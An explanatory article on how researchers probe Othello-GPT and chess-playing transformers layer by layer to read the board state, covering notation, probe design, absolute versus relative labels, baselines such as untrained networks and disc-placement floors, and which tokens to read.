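# Reading the board from each layer of Othello and chess transformers

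## Othello, chess and the transformers trained on their move records

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for each symbol that might come next. Researchers have trained small transformers only on written records of Othello or chess games, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. The moves these networks predict are still almost always legal. The numbers they compute between input and output also contain the board position, so a small classifier given those numbers can identify what is on nearly every square.

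Because a transformer computes in a stack of layers, the classifier can be applied to each layer to find the depth at which the board becomes readable. Accuracy usually rises through the early layers and peaks in the middle or later ones, and in several models it then drops a little before the output. The rise is expected because the network needs several steps to work out the position from the moves. The drop is more puzzling because the legal moves depend on the position, yet the position becomes harder to read just where the network selects a move. Explaining this requires first understanding how the games are written down and how a transformer passes information from layer to layer.

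### Two games as lists of moves

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed board games for this kind of study. A chess record determines the exact position after every move, whereas nobody can write down exactly the state of affairs behind ordinary prose. They examined only the model's output. They gave the model the beginning of a game and the starting square of the next move, and checked whether it then named a square the piece could legally reach. After training on 200,000 games, the model named a legal square 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player actually moved, and 91.9% of the time for some other movable piece. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied the idea to Othello, whose rules are simpler, and also looked inside the network.

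In Othello, Black and White play on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs on the centre squares. Black moves first. A move places one disc on an empty square, and is legal only if an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal run of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. Every disc in such a run flips to the mover's colour. A player without a legal move forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves.

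Othello move records leave out forfeited turns. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points out that the same colour then moves twice in a row, so whether a move's number is odd or even does not reliably show whose turn it is. The only reliable way to tell is to replay the game.

A three-move Othello opening shows why the board is not a simple function of the move list. Columns are lettered a to h, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from the top. The game starts with White on d4 and e5 and Black on e4 and d5, and the first three moves are f5, f4 and d3.

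1. Black's disc on f5 flanks e5 against d5, and e5 turns black.
2. White's disc on f4 flanks e4 against d4, and e4 turns white.
3. Black's disc on d3 flanks d4 against d5 and, along the diagonal, e4 against f5. Both turn black.

The square e4 has now been black, white and black again, though it never appears in the record. The last flip also needed the disc Black placed on f5 two moves earlier. If White plays f6 instead of f4, the same move to d3 flips only d4, and if White plays d6, the move to d3 is illegal. A move's effect on the board therefore depends on the moves before it.

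Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, because a disc is never removed once placed. The colours are harder to decode, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much harder. The moves fully determine the board, so a perfect decoder exists, but a linear decoder that receives only the placements, without the flips, gets about 77% to 81% of the squares right, depending on how the labels name the colours.

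Chess records come in two common notations. Portable Game Notation (PGN) numbers the turns and gives each piece and its destination. In "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", a white pawn moves to e4, a black pawn to e5 and a white knight to f3. Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation gives the starting and ending squares, so White's first move becomes "e2e4". When a pawn reaches the last row, the UCI move ends with a letter for the piece it becomes, as in "b7b8q".

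PGN and UCI each omit information about a move that only the board supplies. PGN usually omits the starting square. Toshniwal and colleagues give a position in which a white move beginning with B could belong to the bishop on c1 or the one on f1. UCI omits the piece, so identifying the piece that just moved late in the game requires tracing it back through its earlier moves. UCI also doesn't mark captures, and it records castling as a king move, though a rook moves too. A chess move changes fewer squares than many Othello moves do, but each chess square has 13 possible states (empty, or one of six pieces in two colours), while an Othello square has three.

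### From the record to a prediction

A transformer reads a game record as a sequence of units called tokens. Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT has 60 move tokens, one for each square outside the central four. The chess models in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) read PGN one character at a time, so "Nf3" is three tokens. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) splits UCI moves into squares, so "e2e4" becomes e2 and e4. Every Othello move is a single token, but these chess moves can span several, so the chess board is well defined only at a move-ending token, the one that completes the written move.

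The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in Othello-GPT. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. The parts come in blocks, and each block has an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network, or MLP. In a slightly adapted form of the notation in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, with blocks counted from 1 and a rescaling step left out, block k does the following at position t:

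$$\tilde{x}_t^{k} = x_t^{k-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_{k,h}\left(x_{\le t}^{k-1}\right)$$

$$x_t^{k} = \tilde{x}_t^{k} + \mathrm{MLP}_k\left(\tilde{x}_t^{k}\right)$$

The first line adds the output of several attention heads, indexed by h. Each head takes a weighted mixture of information from different positions, so it can bring information about an earlier move to the position where the model is processing the current one. The second line works on each position separately. The subscript "≤ t" denotes causal attention, which means that a head at position t can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The vector at position t therefore depends only on the first t tokens, so in Othello it is the natural place to look for the board after t moves.

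A transformer block processes all the moves in the record at the same time. A player who follows a game from its record updates the board once per move, and Nanda and colleagues observe that a transformer working this way would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it must compute the board state differently.

After the last block, L, an output matrix U turns the vector into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

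$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U x_t^{L}\right)$$

The network is trained by next-token prediction on game records. An optimiser adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. If the players in the training games pick at random among their legal moves, the best prediction assigns equal probability to each legal move and none to illegal moves. A network can come close to this only by somehow computing which moves are legal. With human games, it must also predict which legal moves people prefer.

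The arrangement gives a reason why the board might become harder to read near the output. After a middle block, later blocks process the vector at position t further, and attention heads at later positions draw on it. After the last block, only the output matrix uses the vector, to score the next token, so training does not reward a readable board at that point. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) accordingly suggests that Othello-GPT completes its board in the middle layers and takes its moves from there. Davis and colleagues give a similar explanation for why changing the represented board late in their chess model has little effect.

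This argument makes a late drop possible but not necessary. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early block writes stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it or swamps it with larger numbers. The training objective requires neither, so only measurement can show whether a drop occurs.

### The models and how well they play

Most of the measurements concern a handful of networks. Li and colleagues trained the same Othello architecture twice, once on random legal games (the synthetic version) and once on human games (the championship version). For the championship version, they trained on 80% of the roughly 140,000 games in two online collections. Karvonen suspected that the small dataset had limited this version. He turned to chess and trained a shallow and a deep model on the same 16 million human games from the public database of the website Lichess. Davis and colleagues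 used a month of Lichess games.

| Model | One token is | Blocks | Width | Training data | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, synthetic (Li and colleagues) | a move | 8 | 512 | 20 million random legal games | 99.99% |
| Othello-GPT, championship (Li and colleagues) | a move | 8 | 512 | 80% of about 140,000 human games | 94.83% |
| Chess, shallow (Karvonen) | a character | 8 | 512 | 16 million human games | 99.6% |
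| Chess, deep (Karvonen) | a character | 16 | 512 | 16 million human games | 99.8% |
| Chess, UCI (Davis and colleagues) | a square or promotion letter | 12 | 768 | 94 million games by people and bots | 99.9% |

The last column collects results from separate tests, so small differences in it mean little. For Othello-GPT, it gives the share of positions in which the top-ranked move was legal. The error rates are 0.01% and 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Testing only the top move doesn't show how much probability the model gives to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had the synthetic model generate 1,000 whole games, drawing each move in proportion to its probability, and 885 of them contained no illegal move, which implies roughly one illegal move in 500. Most of the UCI chess model's errors came right after a pawn promotion, which only about one token in a thousand marks.

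Memorised games cannot account for these rates. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular move, a quarter of the game tree. A new model trained on the remaining games had an error rate of only 0.02%. Karvonen checked 100 games that his model had played, and by the tenth turn every one had a sequence of moves that did not appear in the training data.

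This does not establish that the networks keep track of the board. Hazineh and colleagues trained an Othello model with one block and a single attention head, and about 95% of its moves were legal, which suggests that fairly crude computations can produce mostly legal moves. Cao and colleagues also cite work by Keyon Vafa and others on a model trained on championship games. It accepted a next move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. Finding out what a network represents requires examining its activations, the numbers in the residual stream.

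### Probes and layer profiles

The instrument for this is a probe, a classifier that someone trains on the activations of a finished model to predict the state of each square. The model itself stays frozen. The researcher runs it on recorded games, stores the vectors after some block k, and gets the correct answers by replaying the same games with a program that knows the rules. A linear probe has one matrix for each square i, followed by a softmax:

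$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_i^{k} x_t^{k}\right)$$

For Othello-GPT the matrix turns 512 numbers into three scores, and for Karvonen's chess models into 13. A nonlinear probe puts one hidden layer in between, whose units output zero for any negative input (the function known as ReLU):

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_2 x_t^{k}\right)\right)$$

A probe's score is the share of squares it gets right in games it was not trained on. Karvonen trained his probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, and the chess models had not been trained on any of these games. He preferred linear probes because they can compute little by themselves. The board is not a linear function of the moves, so if a linear probe recovers it accurately, the network must have done the nonlinear part of the computation.

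Training a new probe after every block and plotting the scores gives the layer profile, probe accuracy as a function of the block. Write A(k) for the accuracy after block k. The peak layer is the block at which A(k) is highest, and the late fall is the difference between the peak and the last block:

$$\text{late fall} = \max_k A(k) - A(L)$$

In Othello-GPT the late fall can be tiny. Cao and colleagues measured a fall of 0.05 percentage points with a linear probe and called the top of the profile flat. They number layers from 0, as several other papers do, so their layer 5 is the sixth block.

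A layer profile shows how much of the board a given kind of probe can extract, which may be less than the activations contain. Li and colleagues found that linear probes did poorly and nonlinear probes did well on the same activations. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also do well when the labels mark discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. If probe accuracy drops after its peak, the later blocks may have overwritten the board or left it in a form that this probe, with these labels, cannot decode.

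## Choosing the board labels, the probe and the baseline

A linear probe on the same Othello-GPT activations gets about 75% of the squares right when the labels are black, white and empty, and up to 99.6% when they are mine, yours and empty. A probe on an untrained network can also come close to 75%. The accuracy at each layer therefore means little without knowing the labels, the type of probe and the score that is possible without any learned computation.

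### How researchers fit and test a probe

A linear probe on Othello-GPT has 512 weights for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, or 98,304 weights. For both linear and nonlinear probes, an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over all examples, where p is the probability the probe gave to the true state. A confident wrong answer raises this average much more than an uncertain one.

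A linear probe needs little training data compared with the network it reads. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available, but their probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. They stopped training when the loss on 512 validation games stopped improving, then tested on 1,000 other games. Karvonen made five passes through his 10,000 training games.

The test positions should come from different games than the training positions. One Othello move fills a square and flips a few discs, so the positions after moves 30 and 31 agree on most of the board. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a flexible probe can do well by recalling the near-copy. Li and colleagues split individual pairs of activations and square states at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, which allows this kind of leak. The leak probably made little difference to their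 main result, since their best nonlinear probe got 98.3% of the squares right and Nanda and colleagues report 98.7% for the same type of probe with separate test games.

### Why black and white labels defeat a linear probe

Absolute and relative labels describe the same board. If nobody flips a black disc, its absolute label stays "black", but its relative label switches between "mine" and "yours" every time the turn passes to the other player.

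A multiplication connects the two. Let c be the colour of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white. Let s be the player to move, +1 for Black and −1 for White. Let r be the relative label, +1 for mine and −1 for yours. Then

$$c = r \cdot s$$

Suppose the network stores r along one direction of the residual stream and s along another. A linear probe for colour can only compute a weighted sum, f = ar + bs + d. For the probe to work, f must be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

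| Relative label | Player to move | Colour | Value of f | Required sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | Black | black | d + a + b | positive |
| yours | White | black | d − a − b | positive |
| mine | White | white | d + a − b | negative |
| yours | Black | white | d − a + b | negative |

The two values for black discs add up to 2d, and so do the two values for white discs. To get all four cases right, 2d would have to be both positive and negative, which no choice of weights allows. A weighted sum can still get three of the four cases right, but its mistake on the fourth adds a lot to the cross-entropy. If all four cases are equally common, the loss is lowest when a, b and d are all zero, and the probe then does no better than chance.

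Empty squares avoid this problem because "empty" means the same under both sets of labels. An absolute linear probe should therefore recognise empty squares and guess the colours of the others. Li and colleagues report that always guessing "empty" scores 52.95%. If that share of squares were empty, a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the other squares' colours at random would score 0.5295 + 0.4705/2, or about 76%.

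Counting the discs suggests a slightly lower figure. After n moves, 60 − n squares are empty, which averages 30 of 64, or 47%, over the first 59 moves. So the 52.95% is probably the error rate of the constant guess, although a footnote in the same paper gives it as 47%. With 47% of the squares empty, the estimate becomes 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 73.5%. The best absolute linear probe of Nanda and colleagues got 75.0%, which is between the two estimates. Some squares hold one colour more often than the other at a given stage of the game, which could explain accuracy about one percentage point above pure guessing.

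A nonlinear probe can compute the missing product with two hidden units per square:

$$r \cdot s = \max(0,\, r+s) + \max(0,\, -r-s) - 1$$

If r and s are equal, one of the two terms is 2 and the result is 1. If they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. If the square is empty (r = 0), the result is 0, which is also correct.

Conversely, since r = c · s, a linear probe with relative labels would fail on a network that stored only absolute colours and the player to move. We can therefore find out which description the network uses by comparing the two sets of labels on the same activations.

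### From a nonlinear board to a linear one

Li and colleagues used only absolute labels. Their best linear probe on the synthetic model had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for the best linear probe on an untrained copy. With a nonlinear probe, the trained model's error rate fell to 1.7%, while the untrained copy's stayed above 25%. They repeated the experiments 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points. They concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

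The repetitions ruled out chance, but all of them used the same labels. With relative labels, the linear probe of Nanda and colleagues reached 99.6%, higher than the nonlinear probe with absolute labels. In hindsight, relative labels suit the task because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules for both players.

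Nanda and colleagues present this as adding to the earlier finding, not contradicting it. Absolute colour is still a nonlinear function of the activations. They compare it to a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, but the second description fits the formula for gravity better. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on which quantity one looks for.

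Hazineh and colleagues made the same comparison of labels, and their linear probe worked with relative labels even on an Othello model with a single block. A good linear score therefore does not require a deep network, so it is more important to know how much of the score comes from simple facts about the moves.

### Thirteen states in chess

With relative labels, the 13 states of a chess square are empty, my pawn, your pawn and so on. Linear probes on chess models also succeeded only with relative labels, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which uses board games to test a method for breaking activations into interpretable parts.

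Karvonen trained one set of 64 linear probes on positions at White's moves and another on positions at Black's moves. The player to move never changes within a set, so s is constant and the product disappears. "Mine" always means white in the first set and black in the second. The choice between absolute and relative labels matters only when a single probe covers both players' turns.

Overall accuracy can be misleading in chess because many squares are easy to guess. At least half the board is always empty, and many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game. Karvonen therefore also reports an F1 score for each type of piece. F1 combines the share of a probe's "knight" answers that are correct with the share of actual knights that it finds, and equals 1 if both are perfect. On his two trained models, every piece scored at least 0.97. On untrained copies, empty squares scored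 about 0.82 and the pieces between 0.47 and 0.68. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* tested the effect of easy squares more directly by excluding empty squares and the initial board state. The linear probe's F1 score dropped only from 0.99 to 0.98, so easy squares do not account for the result.

### What a probe can score without a learned board

The simplest baseline predicts that every square is empty, which is right about 46% of the time in Othello. A better one predicts the most common state of each square at each move number, regardless of which moves were played in the particular game. Nanda and colleagues computed these states from 60,000 training games and got 61.8% of the squares right.

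An untrained network supplies some of that information. Its randomly weighted attention heads still mix earlier moves into the vector at the current position, so a probe can learn to detect which squares the players have used. Li and colleagues' linear probes on an untrained network got between 71.1% and 73.3% of the squares right. A probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colours of the others would be expected to get 73.5%, almost exactly the upper figure. Karvonen's untrained chess models reached 74.7% and 75.0%. The similarity to the Othello results is partly a coincidence, because a square has a different number of possible states in each game.

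| Baseline | Squares right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, always guess empty | 46% | *How High Is 0.6?* |
| Othello, most common state for each square and move number | 61.8% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Othello, untrained network, linear probe | 71.1–73.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Othello, untrained network, nonlinear probe | 73.6–74.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Othello, untrained network, linear probe | 33.9–37% | Nanda and colleagues |
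| Chess, untrained networks, linear probe | 74.7% and 75.0% | Karvonen |

Two of these rows describe nearly the same experiment but differ by more than 35 percentage points. Different labels cannot explain the gap, because empty squares are the same under both sets of labels, so a linear probe should reach about 73% with either. A score of 35% is even below the 46% for always guessing empty, which any properly trained probe could learn to do. A different way of calculating accuracy probably doesn't explain the gap either. If Nanda and colleagues had weighted the three states equally, a constant guess would score one in three, but their 61.8% for the most common state agrees with an ordinary accuracy of 62% in *How High Is 0.6?*.

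A probe with random weights would also score one in three, so the probe on their untrained network may have learned almost nothing. The paper does not explain the figure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a similar number. That study trained a relative linear probe with 99.4% accuracy, removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe got 33%, which the study calls random and takes as evidence that the network has no second linear copy of the board. But this probe, too, could have done better by always guessing empty, so its low score needs an explanation before it can support that conclusion. Li and colleagues' figure of about 73% is the safer baseline for judging a layer profile because it matches what a probe should get from occupancy alone.

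Linear probe accuracy also drops slightly in the untrained network, from 73.3% after the first block to 71.1% after the last. A drop with depth therefore does not by itself show that training taught the later blocks to discard the board.

### How much of the score comes from disc placement

An untrained network is an awkward baseline because nobody chose what information it keeps. *How High Is 0.6?*, from October 2026, instead specifies the information directly. Its "floor" is the accuracy a decoder can reach from a simple description of the moves. Its "ceiling" is the accuracy that is possible from the full input, which is exactly 1 in Othello because the moves determine the board. The space between them is the headroom, and a probe with accuracy A recovers this share of it:

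$$U = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{1 - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The study used Li and colleagues' synthetic model and 1,000 new games of random legal moves. It took eight random positions from each game and divided the games into 60% for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and decoder, and 20% for testing. The floors came from three descriptions of the moves, each with more information than the last:

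1. the move number and the square's position on the board;
2. also whether one of the last four moves was on that square, who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move;
3. also whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

The third description is the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Any accuracy above the baseline set by this description has to come from information about flips. The next table compares linear decoders that received this description, the activations, or both.

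| Input to the linear decoder | Absolute labels | Relative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disc placement | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both together | 0.767 | 0.989 |

With absolute labels, the activations do worse than disc placement, and adding them to the placement description does not improve the score, so this result is no evidence that the network has computed a flip. With relative labels, the activations beat placement by almost 18 percentage points, which is about 93% of the possible improvement.

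The absolute comparison has two weaknesses. First, the placement description records who placed a disc relative to the player to move, so a linear decoder of absolute colour has the same product problem as the probe. Boosted decision trees, which can compute products, raise the absolute floor to 0.80, even further above the linear probe. Second, the probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square. Li and colleagues used more data, and their best absolute linear probe got 79.6%, higher than the linear placement score but no higher than the trees.

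The small training set matters more for the nonlinear probe. It scored 0.892 with absolute labels, which recovers only 45% of the headroom above the boosted-tree floor. Li and colleagues' 98.3% would recover about 91% of it. The study describes its probe scores as lower bounds. It also notes that a description that roughly approximates flips would raise the floor, so the recovered share depends on which descriptions one chooses to count as simple.

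The placement floor depends only on the moves, so it is the same for every layer and appears as a horizontal line on a plot of the layer profile. For a linear probe with relative labels, the floor is about 81%, which leaves about 19 points of headroom. A layer that scores 90% has recovered about half of that headroom, and each percentage point is about 5% of it.

With absolute labels, a linear probe's accuracy varies little across layers. The absolute linear probes of Nanda and colleagues all score between 74.4% and 75.0%, apart from the one at the earliest layer. Relative labels show a steady improvement over the same layers, so using absolute labels alone could wrongly suggest that the later layers add nothing to the board representation.

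### When the probe does the work

Even with the right labels and a good baseline, the probe may compute part of the board itself. A powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and replay the game. It would then score 100% on any layer that preserved the moves, even if the network had not computed any flips. No layer can contain more information about the board than the moves do. The network can change how easy the board is to extract from one layer to the next, but how easy it is also depends on what the probe can compute.

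Testing the nonlinear probe on an untrained network partly checks whether the probe can work out flips itself from raw traces of the moves. If it can, it should also do well there. Li and colleagues found that it got at most 74.6%, barely more than the linear probe's 73.3%, so the 98.3% on the trained network must depend on something the network learned.

This check cannot rule out that a trained network computes most of what is needed and leaves the last step to the probe. In Othello-GPT, for example, the network provides "mine or yours" and the player to move, and the nonlinear probe multiplies them. The control on the untrained network did not reveal this because that network had no "mine or yours" labels for the probe to multiply.

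The size of the probe also affects the profile. Li and colleagues varied the number of hidden units and found that larger probes were more accurate. A larger probe can finish calculations that an early layer has only begun, so it would probably raise accuracy more in the early layers than near the peak, where there is little left to gain. The board would then seem to become readable at an earlier layer. Profiles are comparable only if they come from probes of the same type and size.

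Nanda and colleagues prefer linear probes for this reason, and because a linear probe gives a direction that researchers can add to the activations to test whether the network uses it. They acknowledge that other researchers consider linear classifiers inadequate. A linear probe may score low because the labels were poorly chosen. Some of a nonlinear probe's high score may come from the probe's own computation.

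A probe can also have fewer free weights than an ordinary linear one. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, made all squares share the same description of the three states. Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map M that turns the activations into a matrix. The score for state c on square i is

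$$\ell_{i,c} = r_i^{\top}\, M(x_t^{k})\, f_c$$

This probe uses 52 numbers per square and two per state. It has 56,582 weights, less than 58% of the linear probe's 98,304, and still reaches 99% with relative labels. The state vectors need at least two dimensions. One mainly separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

Lee and colleagues could also recover the ordinary linear probe's directions from the weights of their probe. The match was almost perfect with 64 numbers per square, but this is unsurprising because the new form hardly restricts the probe at that size. The smaller version's 99% accuracy is more informative about capacity, since it shows that a linear probe's high score does not depend on the freedom to fit each of the 64 squares separately.

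## Choosing which move or token to read

After every block, a transformer has one activation vector for each token in the record. A layer profile therefore depends on which tokens the researcher reads, as well as on the labels and the probe. In Othello the board is well defined at every token, but it is harder to decode at some points in the game. In chess it is unclear which board the probe should predict partway through a move.

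### Turns and forfeits in Othello

Relative labels switch every turn. So when Cao and colleagues plot a probe's scores before and after a move, every disc that does not flip crosses from one side of the plot to the other. They point out that this follows from the labelling and is not a finding about the model.

The record does not mark forfeits, so the researcher has to replay each game to know whose discs are "mine". Counting odd and even moves instead would swap "mine" and "yours" at every position after a forfeit, until a second forfeit swapped them back.

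The shortcut can lower a probe's measured accuracy. If it gives the wrong player at a share q of test positions, and discs fill an average share d of the squares at those positions, a perfect probe would lose q · d of its accuracy. With q at 5% and d at 85%, the loss would be about four percentage points, compared with a late fall of 0.05 points in the same network.

Wrong turn labels could also change the shape of the profile. Suppose the early blocks computed the turn from the number of moves and the later blocks corrected it for forfeits. A probe with odd-even labels would then score lower on the later blocks because the corrected turn would disagree with the labels.

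Replaying the game does not determine whether "mine" refers to the player who moves next or to the opponent of the player who has just moved. These are the same player except after a forfeit, when the two definitions give opposite labels for every disc. Cao and colleagues use the player who moves next, which fits a network trained to predict the next move. They also exclude positions next to a forfeit from their test of single flips, because a player who moves twice in a row reverses the label change that the test expects.

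### The first position in the record

Cao and colleagues found that after the sixth block of Othello-GPT, the vector at the first move has a norm, or length, of about 300, compared with about 23 at every other position. They call this position, which they number 0, an attention sink. An attention head's weights must add up to one even when no position holds information useful to that head, and in many transformers the weight then goes to the first token. Othello-GPT's game records have no start symbol, so the first move serves as the sink.

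A linear probe's scores grow in proportion to the length of its input vector. If the vector at position 0 pointed in the same direction as a vector elsewhere, its scores would be 13 times as large. A wrong answer at position 0 can therefore add much more to the cross-entropy than one elsewhere, so the optimiser may fit the probe to this one unusual vector and make it less accurate on the others.

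Leaving out position 0, the first move, loses almost nothing, because Othello has only four opening moves and 58 of the 64 squares are in the same state after all of them. Cao and colleagues drop it, which leaves 58 of the network's 59 input positions. Keeping it could matter when the effects being measured are small. If a probe did three percentage points worse at position 0 than elsewhere, the average over all 59 positions would drop by 0.05 points, which is as large as the entire late decline in their results.

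### Accuracy over the course of a game

Nanda and colleagues plotted probe accuracy for each move number in Othello and found that it falls toward the end of the game. Accuracy would fall somewhat even if the network tracked every disc equally well throughout, because empty squares are easy to recognise and each move replaces one with a disc. If a probe recognised every empty square and misread 1% of discs, it would get 99.8% of the squares right after move 10, when the board has 14 discs, but only 99.0% after move 59, when it has 63. A larger fall would mean that the discs had become harder to read. The network may also have less need for a complete board late in the game, since Nanda and colleagues found that in endgames it often computes the legal moves before it computes the board.

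In chess the effect of empty squares is reversed, because captures clear the board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and fitted a linear board probe to each. They report accuracy over all squares and "piece accuracy", which counts only squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one. As the game goes on, the probes get steadily worse at identifying pieces, but their overall accuracy stays high because they correctly classify the growing number of empty squares.

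As pieces leave the board, a probe's accuracy over all squares can rise even if it recognises a smaller share of the pieces. With 32 pieces on the board, a probe that recognises every empty square and 90% of the pieces gets 95% of the squares right. With 10 pieces left, it could recognise only 75% of them and still get 96% of the squares right. Balogh and Jelasity tried to correct the bias toward empty squares by giving piece squares 2 to 20 times as much weight in training, but piece accuracy improved only slightly.

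Early chess positions are easy for a different reason. Most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a probe can guess much of the board from how far the game has progressed. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports an example from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector with a few features from a large learned set. After the first block, where linear probes find very little board information, the autoencoder's F1 score for reconstructing the board was 0.52. Excluding pieces on their starting squares lowered the score to 0.01. A sample with many opening positions can therefore make the first block seem to contain much more board information than it does and flatten the early rise of the profile.

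The same study found that a linear probe could predict facts that depend on the stage of the game even from the activations of an untrained chess network. Its F1 score was 0.89 for whether the player to move could still castle, 0.85 for whether that player still had a queen, and only 0.26 for the positions of the pieces.

Li and colleagues found that, within a single position, probes on Othello-GPT are most accurate on squares whose state is neither very new nor very old. Anyone repeating this measurement has to count a square's age from its last change of colour or occupancy, because the relative label of an unflipped disc changes whenever the turn passes.

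New flips are still clearly visible in the activations. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 Othello moves that each flipped exactly one disc, and compared each with another legal move from the same position that left that disc alone. After the sixth block, they subtracted the probe's score for "yours" from its score for "mine" on the disc's square. The result differed between the two moves by 13.98 on average, which changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than a million. So the network has usually registered a flip at the same token that causes it. This average doesn't measure how often the probe misses a new flip, so it is compatible with slightly lower accuracy on new states.

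If new flips become readable only in later blocks, a sample with many recent flips will produce a later rise than a sample with few. Two profiles are therefore comparable only if their test positions come from similar stages of the game. Cao and colleagues describe the move number as the strongest nuisance variable in their test of single flips, meaning that it affects the result but isn't what they want to study. They controlled for it by taking 40 of their 1,000 moves from each of 25 move numbers.

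Test positions should also stay within the game lengths that the network saw in training. Balogh and Jelasity limited their training games to 150 moves, and many of their models suddenly began making illegal moves beyond that length. A low probe score on such a position would reflect the limits of the training data more than anything about the layers.

### A chess move one character at a time

Karvonen's chess models read one character per token, so the opening "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" takes 13 tokens. The table shows what a reader who knows the rules can work out after each token.

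| Token | Character | What the record determines so far | Board defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | starting position | yes |
| 2 | . | starting position, White to move | yes |
| 3 | e | a white pawn is going to e3 or e4 | no |
| 4 | 4 | white pawn on e4, Black to move | yes |
| 5 | space | unchanged | yes |
| 6 | e | a black pawn is going to e6 or e5 | no |
| 7 | 5 | black pawn on e5, White to move | yes |
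| 8 | space | unchanged | yes |
| 9 | 2 | unchanged | yes |
| 10 | . | unchanged | yes |
| 11 | N | one of five knight moves | no |
| 12 | f | only Nf3 is legal, but the move is unfinished | no |
| 13 | 3 | white knight on f3, Black to move | yes |

Tokens 4, 7 and 13 each end a move. The board stays the same through the spaces, turn numbers and periods that follow, so the position after Black's first move is the correct answer for four tokens in a row.

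At the four tokens marked "no", a researcher could use the last completed board as the label, but it is unclear whether the network should represent that board. At token 12, for example, the move is unfinished, but f3 is the only square that fits for the knight, so the network could already represent the knight there. Scoring a probe against the old board would count this as an error.

It is sometimes unclear where a move ends. In the game records that the chess models read, "0-0" means castling kingside and "0-0-0" means castling queenside, so after "0-0" the move may be complete or may have two more characters to come. A pawn move to the last row is also incomplete until the record names the new piece.

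*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports that linear probes find little board information at some characters of the game record, even though the board is defined there. This makes sense because the network is trained to predict the next character, which doesn't always require the board. After the "2" in "2.", it can predict the period without board information, but after the period it has to predict the first character of White's move. Later characters can also use board information from earlier ones, so the network doesn't need a complete copy at every character.

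### Where chess researchers read the board

Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so "mine" always refers to the same color within each set of probes. Separate training also lets each set adapt to vectors from one character. In PGN, a period comes right before White's move and a space right before Black's, so a single probe for both would have to work on vectors from two different characters.

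*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* uses only the periods. At a period, the last move is complete, it is White's turn, and the network is about to choose a move. A program can also find the periods without knowing any chess, which avoids the problem with castling. But this choice leaves out the boards right after White's moves, so the result describes only half the positions in a game.

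UCI notation has no periods. Balogh and Jelasity's models read each square as one token, so a move takes two tokens, or three if a pawn promotes. Balogh and Jelasity train and test their probes only on the last token of each move, because the network should not be expected to have completed a move before it has read all of it. A separate program marks these tokens. UCI does not name the piece that moves, so the program has to follow the game to tell whether "e7e8" is a complete rook move or a pawn move that still needs a promotion token.

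Their probes also use absolute labels, with no separate groups for White and Black. If the network stored colours only relative to the player to move, a linear probe should have trouble telling white pieces from black ones. But on the model trained with ordinary next-token prediction on 16 million Lichess games, the probe classified 97.0% of all squares correctly, with a piece accuracy of 91.8%. A correct answer requires both the type and the colour of the piece, so absolute colour must be largely readable in that network. Karvonen's reason for using separate groups may therefore not apply to every chess model.

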